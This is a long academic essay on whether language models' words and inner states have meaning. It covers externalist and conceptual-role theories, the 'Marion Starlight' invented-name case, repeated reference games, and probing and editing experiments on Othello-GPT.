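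This account also explains why Sita's report was false, since she selected the word for the animal. The bat example therefore does not show that intentions determine meaning. Stone and Stojnić argue that a model's context-dependent vectors select words in a similar way. They compare the model's output to a chess program's, which makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

They also explain pronouns by rules of language. People hear "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" as a mistake, even though the speaker obviously means Thatcher. A rule seems to tie "her" to Reagan, the object of the first clause. This is good evidence that a speaker's intentions do not always determine what a pronoun refers to.

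But Stone and Stojnić also discuss "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him". Liz poked Phil if the sentence describes her reaction to the tickling, and Stanley if it compares two things that happened to him. Something has to determine which reading is correct, and for a human speaker it might be an intention. A model may lack such an intention, so some of its pronouns may have no definite reference, but it does not follow that all its words are meaningless.

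### Meaning from relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object to the octopus story because it assumes that words get their meaning from reference. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine is possible. We also can't learn what "postage stamp" means by listing stamps, since we would accept stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or scent stamps for letters between intelligent ants. All of these are, roughly, things that someone pays for and attaches to a letter to get it delivered. A model that relates stamps to payment, letters and delivery in the right way has some of the meaning of "postage stamp".

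This conceptual-role theory has to explain how a model could learn such roles from text. Piantadosi and Hill answer that people's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner can infer the concepts from the text, much as one can infer a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements. They cite research in which a model trained on text recovered much of how colours relate to one another. On their view, reference is one optional part of a concept. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut because it does not know what coconuts look like, but people who had never heard of H₂O also lacked part of the concept of water.

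If they are right, the meaning is the model's own, in the sense that it depends on how the model's inner states relate to one another and not on how anyone reads them. The model would still have learned that meaning from people, as a pupil learns from a teacher. In Adams's terms, it would be causally but not semantically derived.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that relations alone leave too many interpretations open. Suppose a model uses "and" exactly as logic requires. An electronic gate that gives 1 only when both its inputs are 1 follows the same pattern, and its 1s and 0s might stand for true and false, high and low voltage, or bright and dim lights. The pattern does not even determine whether the gate computes "and" or "or". If 1 stands for false and 0 for true, the output is false only when both inputs are false, which is the rule for "or".

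A language model has far more structure than one gate, and that structure rules out many interpretations. Piantadosi and Hill also mention research in which models needed only a few examples linking words to things before they could match the rest of their structure to the world. This suggests that relations among words provide most of what a model needs to connect its words to the world, but not all, since the models still needed the examples. A model might therefore have some content of its own for "stamp", while its "Peano" would refer to a particular man only because of the word's history.

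### Training data and what readers can learn

Cappelen and Dever defend a version of externalism designed for machines. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a score of 550. The network's calculations do not show why 550 is about her creditworthiness and not, say, her taste in films. The explanation lies in its training, in which developers adjusted the network until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same program might have learned to predict people's political affiliation.

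Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can use a name to refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of a model's information under that name came from a famous boxer, on this proposal a message telling another Muhammad his credit score would be about the boxer.

This objection again assumes that a name has only one vector. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so they can presumably distinguish two Muhammads when the context makes clear which one is meant. But the objection does show that Cappelen and Dever should look for the source of the information a model uses on a particular occasion, not the source of everything associated with a spelling. Rhee also accepts that models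 could inherit reference from people, but argues that a causal chain does not explain how a model selects the right information in context.

To choose among externalist theories, Cappelen and Dever suggest preferring the one on which people who interpret a system gain the most knowledge from it. The bank learns something about Lucie if it reads 550 as her credit score, but will probably form a false belief if it reads 550 as her number of Twitter followers.

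Hattiangadi and Schoubye also advise readers to choose the interpretation that will teach them most, but only to get the most out of a pretence. The two sides might therefore recommend the same reading of every output and still disagree about whether it means anything. On Cappelen and Dever's proposal, the meaning depends on readers in general but not on any one reader's opinion, so a person can misread the score. The meaning is inherited, because it comes from training data that people supplied and depends on what people can learn.

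In a later book, which Stone and Stojnić discuss, the same two philosophers go much further and say that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. They have also argued that people who use ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, soon lose the impression of talking to an agent, but people who use language models do not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* replies that better performance may only strengthen the illusion.

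### Using a public language

Grindrod uses a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans to explain how models' words can have meaning. Each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers deal with the bearer directly and can add information, while consumers rely on what others have added. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle", but we can still use the name to talk about him. Grindrod argues that models are consumers of every name they use. Their answers show that they have stored the relevant information, and in tests they can identify "Barbara" as a person and "NHS" as an organisation.

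Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because different people can share a name. Grindrod leaves this requirement out and mentions a proposal that later conversation can settle which person the name refers to instead. That might work for a long exchange about one person named Muhammad, but not for a single sentence that nobody follows up.

Grindrod also uses Ruth Millikan's theory that people keep repeating words because the words do something useful for speakers and hearers. On this theory, a word gets its meaning from this history of repetition, whatever the speaker is thinking. The ant's trail is not part of any such history, since it resembles a sentence only by chance.

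The case is less clear for a very simple program that chooses each word by looking up which word most often follows the previous one. Its "Peano" also comes from people's use of the name, but Grindrod excludes the program because it probably misses the reasons people use a word when they do, whereas a language model picks up many of them.

This line is hard to defend. A photocopier detects nothing about why people use words, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful. They say the copier preserves the original's meaning. A language model writes new sentences, so it cannot preserve the meaning of a whole text in this way, but it could still preserve the meanings of the words.

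Grindrod thinks that a model's words have meaning inherited from human speakers, and calls models parasitic on those speakers. But Grindrod is sceptical that models have thoughts, and denies that training them to predict text gives them mental content.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a similar view. They say that models do not solve the problem of connecting symbols to the world but get round it by using text that people have already connected. For a person in situation *h*, they compare two sets of propositions. P_human(*h*) contains what an ideally placed person could learn from reliable sources, and P_AI(*h*) contains what readers take the model's output to say. The output is free of hallucination if

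P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that everything in the first set is also in the second. People supply both the sources and the interpretation of the output. But this standard has an odd result for discoveries. A true statement that appears in no human source would count as a hallucination, unless the ideal person could also work it out.

### Meaning in human practice

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that meaning comes entirely from the human side. Only the people who receive an output enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable, and an output counts for something only if people take it up. Fenoglio relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words have meaning through their use in shared activities, and on Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something means making a commitment that others can challenge. A more capable model would not change this,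 because the model lacks a position in a human practice, not an ability. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

This is plausible for assertions but less so for words. Suppose a chatbot writes "A bat is a mammal" in a log file that nobody opens. If words have meaning only once someone takes them up, that line has none, yet a letter means something before anyone opens the envelope. Fenoglio could answer that meaning depends on the shared practice of using and correcting words, not on what one reader does. English speakers already have standards for "bat" and "mammal", so the line in the log would have meaning. Fenoglio's view would then be close to Grindrod's. Both would hold that meaning comes from human practice, but they would still disagree about whether a model uses words or only provides them for people to use.

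### Inheriting meaning without originating it

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a language called English\*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with exactly the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on their text would presumably end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that models respond to patterns and not to whether text is intelligible.

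An externalist can accept this and still say that both models' outputs have meaning. One model would produce English and the other English\*, just as people on Earth and Twin Earth use the same word for different liquids. Nothing inside the models would differ, so the difference in meaning would have to come from their histories, as it did for the coin detector in Panama. A conceptual-role theorist could object that the two models share whatever content their inner relations give them, but that content would not connect "Peano" to one man rather than another.

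So a model's words can inherit meaning even if the model originates none. Luke's "Peano" also inherits its meaning, since he never met Peano and did not choose the name. Luke has thoughts, and if any thoughts have original content, his do, but they don't connect the name to Peano. A model's "Peano" may therefore refer to Peano even if the model has no thoughts of its own, so the reference is no evidence that it has any.

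Many of a model's sentences are new, but the rules of English determine what they mean, just as the rules of decimal notation determine what a new numeral means. A name that a chatbot has just made up is a harder case, because it has no history of use that could give it a meaning.

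## A chatbot that invents the name "Marion Starlight"

Some researchers think language models are like libraries, which contain the name "Peano" on many pages without having any thoughts about Peano. On this view, a model's words mean only what people's words already meant. Names that a model invents are a hard case for this view.

### Models as libraries and markets

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a cultural technology, like writing or the printing press. Such technologies let people use what others have learned. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) extends the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know and want, so a trader can act on it without knowing how the goods are made. A model similarly condenses a huge amount of writing. On this view, someone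 who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the model's answers.

Farrell and colleagues think it is a mistake to see models as intelligent agents. They say that models, unlike people and other animals, do not act on a changing world, revise their beliefs when they get new evidence, or set themselves new goals. Making models larger will not change this, they say, though some other kind of machine might one day do these things. *AI as Social Technology* also calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The contrast with people and animals is less sharp than it was in early 2025. The CAD agents discussed earlier run their own programs and correct their mistakes, although people still set their tasks.

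New output is compatible with the cultural-technology view. A price, for example, may be a number that no trader had in mind, and it carries information that no single trader had. But defenders of the view need to explain how a sentence nobody has written before can get its meaning from people.

### From a photocopier to a language model

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the name "bibliotechnism" for the claim that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If that is true, any meaning in a model's text must depend on the meaning of text that people wrote.

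They call this derivative meaning. A word has basic meaning if an agent wrote or said it, and a copy of that word has derivative meaning. This distinction differs from the one between original and derived intentionality. Otto's notebook entry has basic meaning because Otto wrote it, although its intentionality is derived. A photocopy of the entry has derivative meaning.

Lederman and Mahowald build their case one machine at a time, starting with the photocopier. If a biographer writes that Shakespeare was born in 1564, a photocopy of the page is also about Shakespeare, because a causal chain connects its words to the biographer's. The copies would still be about Shakespeare even if the page blew into a faulty photocopier and was copied by accident.

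Suppose a program picks single words at random from a large collection of human writing and prints them in a row. Each word is a copy of one that somebody wrote, so "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet. Nearly all the output is gibberish, but very rarely the program will print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald hold that this sentence as a whole means nothing. Only chance put the words together, as the wind might blow sand into the shape of a sentence.

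Another program replaces each name in a sentence with a name drawn at random from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it means something. "Plato" is a copy of a word that people have used for Plato, and the sentence holds together because the program keeps the grammar of the human-written original.

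Lederman and Mahowald suggest a rough test for whether a machine passes on a feature of its data. The output should reliably have the feature if the data had it, and lack the feature if the data lacked it. For language models, they propose testing intelligibility rather than grammar, because a sentence like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but nonsense. A sentence is intelligible in their sense if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. Language models nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. So even a model's wholly new sentences can have derivative meaning.

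The line between a language model and the random word-picker is less clear. A program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one might print "Shakespeare wrote plays". Lederman and Mahowald judge that this sentence probably means nothing, because only "wrote" connects "Shakespeare" with "plays". That verdict is strange, since the sentence seems no worse than the one about Plato. But reliability comes in degrees, so we should expect some borderline cases.

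Their account also weakens Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from English\*, that models respond to patterns and not to whether text is intelligible. A machine can pass on meaning by responding to something that goes along with it, as a photocopier reliably copies words by responding only to the dark and light areas of a page.

### Robespierre under another name

Lederman and Mahowald then give an example that their own account does not cover. They asked GPT-4, a model released in 2023, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century and wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy. Starlight grew increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, which ran the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian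 Reaction of 1794. Starlight appears to be Maximilien Robespierre.

Presumably no one had ever used "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre. If so, GPT-4 could not have copied the name from text that already used it for him. Unlike Luke's "Peano", the name has no history that leads back to the person. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

The description does not fit Robespierre perfectly. A longer quotation in a draft of the paper says that Starlight's pamphlet also argued for the rights of the third estate, the commoners of France. The most famous pamphlet on that subject was by the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Terror. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. Robespierre is still the best match. It matters whether GPT-4's output was already based on him when it generated the name,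 or came to resemble him only as it added details.

Games with a hidden answer raise the same problem. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) points out that an assistant that says it has picked a number makes a false statement about itself if no number exists anywhere in the system. A chatbot produces its reply one token at a time, and the name "Robespierre" appears nowhere in GPT-4's reply. Its vectors might have contained the choice from the start, or it might not have made a choice until the description ruled out everyone else.

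*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes a way to investigate this. The tester asks a model to choose a secret word, guesses some letters, and then asks in separate copies of the conversation whether the secret is a particular word. If the model says "yes" to several different words, it had not settled on one. Researchers could test Marion Starlight similarly by copying the conversation just after the name first appeared and letting each copy continue. If some copies went on to describe Robespierre and others Joan of Arc, the name would not have referred to anyone in particular when the model wrote it.

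Many newer models reason in writing before they answer, so they can write "Robespierre" in their notes and then invent a name for him. That would make the choice definite and help bibliotechnists a little, since "Robespierre" has derivative meaning and the new name might get its reference from it. They would still have to explain how a system without intentions can make one name stand for the bearer of another.

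### Naming the parts of a new picture

In Lederman and Mahowald's stronger case, there is no older name to borrow from. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, a style known as ASCII art. It then makes up names for parts of the picture and uses them to describe it. Suppose it draws this:

```
      /\        /\
     /  \______/  \
    |   o      #   |
    |______________|
```

It might call the small circle "Velm" and the grid "Tarn", and add, "Velm is to the left of Tarn." That sentence is true, but it would be false if the marks changed places. Nobody could have referred to these marks before, because they did not exist.

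Lederman and Mahowald assumed that language models could do this and did not test it systematically. They relied on earlier research in which models had drawn pictures by writing code and referred to parts of them. Later studies test similar abilities but not this exact task. *ASCIIBench* (2025) uses 5,135 pieces of ASCII art to test how well models recognise and generate such pictures, which is only the first step.

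In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested how five models use made-up names. They showed the models pictures of 90 objects, each with an invented name. A third of the objects were familiar, a third combined familiar things, and a third resembled nothing in the real world. The models then had to label altered versions of the pictures. The models used the invented names most for the new objects and least for familiar ones, such as a chair called "blomwich". A comparison with 2,400 human judgments showed that the models also applied the names too widely, accepting altered objects that people rejected.

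So models can pick up a name for something new, though these were mostly small models. But the names got their reference from the researchers, who chose which of GPT-4o's suggested words went with which object, much as the town council assigned randomly generated street names. In Lederman and Mahowald's task, the model would have to both generate the name and assign it. Current models can very probably produce the right text, so the dispute is mainly about what that text would show.

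### Could a person have supplied the reference?

If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre and GPT-4 has no intentions, the reference presumably came from a person. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates: the people who rated the model's answers in training, the people who created the model, the person who wrote the prompt, and the reader.

Lederman and Mahowald mention a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that human-feedback training helps give a model's words meaning because it brings the model's output into line with people's goals. But the people who rated the output had presumably never seen the name "Marion Starlight", whatever the training does to a model's internal states. Lederman and Mahowald also expect that a model without such training could do the task well enough for its invented names to have an equal claim to refer. This is a conjecture, but researchers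 could test the part about performance by giving a model the task before and after feedback training.

The model's creators are a better candidate. A very precise thermometer may display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. The reading is still about that temperature, because the thermometer's maker intended every reading to be about the temperature it shows. Perhaps a model's creators have a similarly general intention about its words.

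*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends this answer with the example of a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. Their bank's computer sends messages addressed to "Samuel". No employee has either man in mind, but each message is about one of them because of how people set up the system. According to the paper, ChatGPT's designers likewise built it to give true and relevant answers, so its answers can be true or false even though ChatGPT intends nothing.

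Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might create identical models, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. They find it odd to say that only the chatbot's text would have meaning. Dennett's coin detector makes this seem less odd, if we accept that what its states mean also depends on why people installed it.

Stone and Stojnić raise a more serious difficulty. The engineers behind an automatic sign at a railway station decide what information it will give and which words will express it, but a chatbot's developers decide neither. A machine without intentions can still produce new names for new things. For example, a short program might scatter symbols over a page, give each one a random name, and print which symbol is to the left of which. Its names refer to the symbols because the programmer wrote a rule that links them. But GPT-4's developers wrote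 no rule linking "Marion Starlight" to anyone, and a general wish for true answers does not determine whom the name refers to.

The person who wrote the prompt may have intended the new name to refer to whoever the text best described. Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining a program that generates prompts from random words and happens to produce theirs. Nobody would have meant anything by that prompt, but they think the model's answer would still refer to Robespierre. Not everyone will agree. On their account, the random prompt would mean nothing, like the random sentence about Shakespeare. The model's ordinary words would still have derivative meaning from its training text, but that text could not explain the new name.

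Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising candidate. On Cappelen and Dever's theory, what a text means depends on what people could learn by interpreting it. But this seems to give meaning to too many things. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be using an English word. Defenders of the theory could require the words to come from human language. That would exclude the frog, but "Marion Starlight" would then have to depend partly on the ordinary words around it for its meaning.

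Those ordinary words may be the best hope for bibliotechnism. People sometimes introduce a name with a description. In 1888, the police and newspapers began using "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed the Whitechapel murders. "Executed" and "Committee of Public Safety" have derivative meaning, so GPT-4's description could pick out Robespierre, and the name could then refer to him. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that all names in ChatGPT's text work roughly like descriptions. This is implausible for "Peano", since Luke's case shows that a description can pick out the wrong man. But an invented name has no earlier bearer to conflict with the description.

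But people decided to use "Jack the Ripper" for the murderer, and naming usually takes such a decision. If a parrot squawked "I name this ship Victoria" beside a new ship, the ship would still have no name. So a bibliotechnist has to explain why GPT-4's text is more like the newspapers' text than the parrot's squawk. One possible answer is that English readers, by convention, take an unfamiliar name to stand for the person a text goes on to describe. The name would then refer partly because of that convention, even though no one had Marion Starlight in mind.

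### Intentions as the explanation

On a standard theory of names, whoever introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular individual. GPT-4 would meet this requirement if it intended to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight". Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat the example as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their argument assumes that the name refers, that introducing it required an intention, and that no person had that intention.

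Interpretationists have a more direct reason to accept the conclusion, because they hold that a system has intentions if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by how accurate it is, how many situations it covers, and how easily it yields predictions. Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground adds nothing useful when gravity already explains its fall, but ascribing intentions to a language model can be useful because nobody can predict its next answer by working through billions of weights. If GPT-4 means Robespierre by "Marion Starlight", we can easily predict that it will say Starlight was born in northern France and died before Napoleon was crowned. If its answers fit Robespierre one time and Saint-Just the next, the explanation fails, and interpretationists should stop saying that it had Robespierre in mind.

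This is a modest notion of intention. Lederman and Mahowald say that spiders and perhaps fish have intentions too, and they do not claim that language models are conscious.

How much the example should change someone's mind depends on how plausible she finds interpretationism. Suppose she gives it a 20% chance of being true. Suppose also that, if it is true, the example raises the probability that models have intentions from 50% to 80%, while if it is false, the probability stays at 5%. Her overall probability then goes

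from 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

These numbers are invented, but they show how the example can be real evidence for intentions and still leave a reasonable person doubtful.

Someone who rejects interpretationism can deny that the name refers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that models' words mean nothing, and that readers only pretend otherwise. Accurate predictions about Starlight would not persuade them that GPT-4 had an intention. They say the implicit intentions they require are not processes "wholly inaccessible to consciousness, like digestion". Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the milder position that a model's ordinary text has derivative meaning and only its invented names refer to nothing. The drawback is that a player who guessed "Robespierre" would not be right about whom the name referred to, though most people would say she was.

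Another response is that a new name can refer without any matching intention. Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor means Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. A nurse who gives the medicine to Jane can fairly say she followed the instruction. The words were about Jane even though the doctor had Mary in mind. Perhaps "Marion Starlight" similarly refers to the person whom the text describes, whatever happened inside GPT-4.

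The example supports this response only up to a point. "She" is an established word with rules for its use, and the doctor did intend to give an instruction about somebody. Pepp argues in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* that language models' words get their meaning entirely from the language used, while human meaning also depends on what speakers believe and intend. An invented name is difficult for this account too, because it is not yet part of the language. Both accounts need a public rule for new names, such as the convention about descriptions. Given such a rule, the example is weaker evidence for intentions than Lederman and Mahowald suggest.

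### What a controlled test would need

Researchers would need a model whose whole training corpus they could search, as Lederman and Mahowald suggest in their draft. They could then check that nobody had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, or drawn the same picture and named its parts. They should also search for examples of the task itself, since a model might have learned from similar guessing games how to invent names for people. The search would have to include any text from feedback training.

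Prompts that no person wrote are harder to arrange. Lederman and Mahowald's prompt has 47 words. Even if a random program had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each word right, it would produce the whole prompt only about once in 10¹⁴¹ attempts. A more practical method is to leave out the request for a name and create a situation in which names would be useful.

Psychologists already use such a situation, called a repeated reference game. In each round, two players see the same set of pictures, and one has to tell the other which picture she means. Over the rounds, people usually shorten their descriptions and settle on labels. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) notes that language models in earlier studies kept their messages about the same length. Models trained on simulated games between models, however, formed conventions that shortened their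 messages to people. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) uses a text-only version of the game and measures whether a player keeps introducing new words for the same item.

Two copies of a model could play this game with pictures that one of them had just drawn. A program would choose the part to identify in each round, and nobody would ask for names or read the messages during the game. If one copy introduced "Tarn" for the grid, the researchers could redraw the picture with the grid somewhere else and see whether the other copy still used the name for it. They could also replay the game from the moment the name first appeared, to check whether it already referred to the grid.

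If the names passed these checks, it would be hard to explain how the copies used them by pointing to a prompter's request or a reader's interpretation. The designers' influence would be harder to rule out, because they would have chosen a game that rewards the players for identifying the right part. Comparing models with and without training on such games would show whether that reward was needed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that "Tarn" meant nothing until the researchers read the record of the game, but they would have to explain how one copy could use a meaningless word to direct the other to the right part.

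## A model trained on Othello moves, and models trained by feedback

A chatbot's words can get their meaning from English, but its inner states cannot, because no community uses a vector in a computer's memory as a sign for anything. If those states have content, it must come from what causes them, what they do, or how training produced them. Researchers have studied this closely in a small network trained on Othello moves rather than sentences.

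### A network that predicts Othello moves

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre. With each new disc, a player must trap one or more of her opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another disc of her own. She then turns the trapped discs over to her colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, so a reader has to replay the game to know a disc's colour after thirty moves.

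In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on such lists. It has the same design as a language model but a vocabulary of only 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. They did not give it the rules, a picture of the board, or any sign that one square is next to another. They trained one version on 20 million games in which a program chose random legal moves, and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by experts.

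The network was trained to predict the next move, not to win. After training on random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% after training on expert games and 93.29% with no training. Memorising whole games cannot explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues also trained a network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

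### Reading the board from the vectors

One way to predict legal moves is to keep track of the board. To find out whether the network did so, Li and colleagues trained probes to take its vectors partway through a game and report whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network itself. These are the lowest error rates they got from any layer:

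| Probe | Trained on random games | Trained on expert games | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 23.6% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear | 1.7% | 9.4% | 25.4% |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes on all three networks have lower error rates, because even an untrained network's vectors preserve some information about the moves.

The 1.7% error rate suggests that the vectors encode the board. But a nonlinear probe can do some computation itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe worked out the board and the network did not. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by using a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The probe got up to 99.6%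 of squares right, compared with about 75% when it classified discs by colour.

Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to her opponent. Let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then

colour = *m* × *t*

where 1 means black and −1 means white. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives this product. A linear probe therefore cannot recover the colour from a vector that stores *m* and *t* separately, but it can easily read *m*.

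A high score can still mislead if simple facts about the input would have been enough to get it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, which is the score possible from a simple description of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best possible score:

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the floor is set by a program that records which player placed each disc but ignores flips. It gets 80% of squares right. The linear probe for colours gets 74%, so its share of the gap between the floor and a perfect score is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −0.3. That score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovers more than nine-tenths of the gap, which is strong evidence that the network does track them.

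The result also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the game. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy, and learned similar features of it. In *MetaOthello* (2026), networks learned from a mixture of games with different rules, and linear probes could still recover the board in each variant.

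### Changing the board inside the network

A vector could encode the Othello board without the model using it to make predictions, just as a petrol gauge shows the fuel level but moving its needle to "full" does not make the car go any further. Li and colleagues therefore changed the vectors and checked whether the predictions changed.

Suppose it is Black's turn and part of a row looks like this:

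```
before the edit:   empty   white   black
after the edit:    empty   black   black
```

Li and colleagues adjusted the vectors until the probe's output showed a black disc in the middle instead of a white one, left the list of moves unchanged, and let the network finish its calculation. Before the edit, Black could play on the empty square because the new disc would trap the white one, but now there is nothing in this row to trap. If the network uses the encoded board, it should stop predicting a move to the empty square, unless another line makes that move legal.

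They tested 1,000 such edits. If the edited board allowed, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 when they compared the network's original predictions with the edited boards. In another 1,000 cases, where the edited board could never arise in a legal game, the average was 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the edit. This second result is especially informative because the network could not have learned which moves usually follow such a board.

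Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit:

*x*′ = *x* + *αd*

Here *x* is the network's vector, *d* is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty", and *α* sets the size of the push. The researchers made the change at every layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), editing one layer also has some effect, but editing several works better because the network is already using its representation of the board while building it up over many layers.

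*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often arrives at the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the full board. Shortcuts may be enough at that stage, since few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. Editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, however, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

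### Predicting well without tracking the board

A network might predict Othello moves from patterns in the lists without fully tracking the board, much as Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles without knowing about gravity. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes evidence of this from Vafa and colleagues, who studied a network trained on expert games. The network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after a different opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games.

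Legal moves in Othello depend only on the board and whose turn it is, so a network that had learned the rules would predict the same legal moves however the players reached that position. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and let a probe read the board from it almost perfectly, while probably relying on memorised patterns. "Almost perfectly" overstates the results for the expert-trained network that Li and colleagues tested, which had 5.17% illegal predictions and a 9.4% probe error. The network trained on random games did not have the problem that Vafa and colleagues found. Expert games cover far fewer positions, so memorised patterns are more useful for predicting them.

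Even the better network follows the rules only approximately. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gave to illegal moves stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by the 58th move.

### Probes on language models

Language models are harder to test because the text often reveals the answer. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama 2 encodes the coordinates of places. Garg found that short strings of letters in a place's name predict its coordinates fairly well, scoring 0.61 for places around the world on a scale where 1 is perfect. The published probes recovered 63–77% of the gap between that score and 1, so the model's vectors contain more information about location than the spelling does. For places within New York City, however, spelling alone scored 0.33 and the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36, which are no evidence that the model has a map of the city.

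Garg also rechecked probes by Marks and Tegmark that separate true statements from false ones. After training only on comparisons of numbers, the probes classified Spanish–English translations as correct or incorrect with 97% accuracy. A program that had learned word and letter patterns from the same comparisons did no better than guessing. Wording alone therefore does not easily explain the probes' success, but that success does not show that the model uses the information the probes detect.

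### One structure, many possible matches

If a network's vectors encode a structure that matches the Othello board, it is still unclear which board they match. The starting position looks the same after a half-turn, and renaming every square after the one opposite it turns every legal game into another legal game, so the vectors match the rotated board as well as the original. They also match the same game played with pebbles and shells, or a list of 64 numbers with no discs.

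Philosophers call this kind of match a structural correspondence. It pairs items inside a system with items outside it so that relations among the inside items mirror relations among the outside ones. Such pairings are easy to find, so a correspondence alone cannot determine what a state of the system is about.

Landau and Keren apply this point to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' proposal that large models become more alike inside because they are all approaching the structure of one underlying reality. The evidence is that different models tend to give similar vectors to the same pairs of inputs. Landau and Keren reply that even if two models organise information in the same way, this doesn't show what either model's states are about or when they are wrong. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who argue that larger models offer more opportunities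 for accidental matches. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared.

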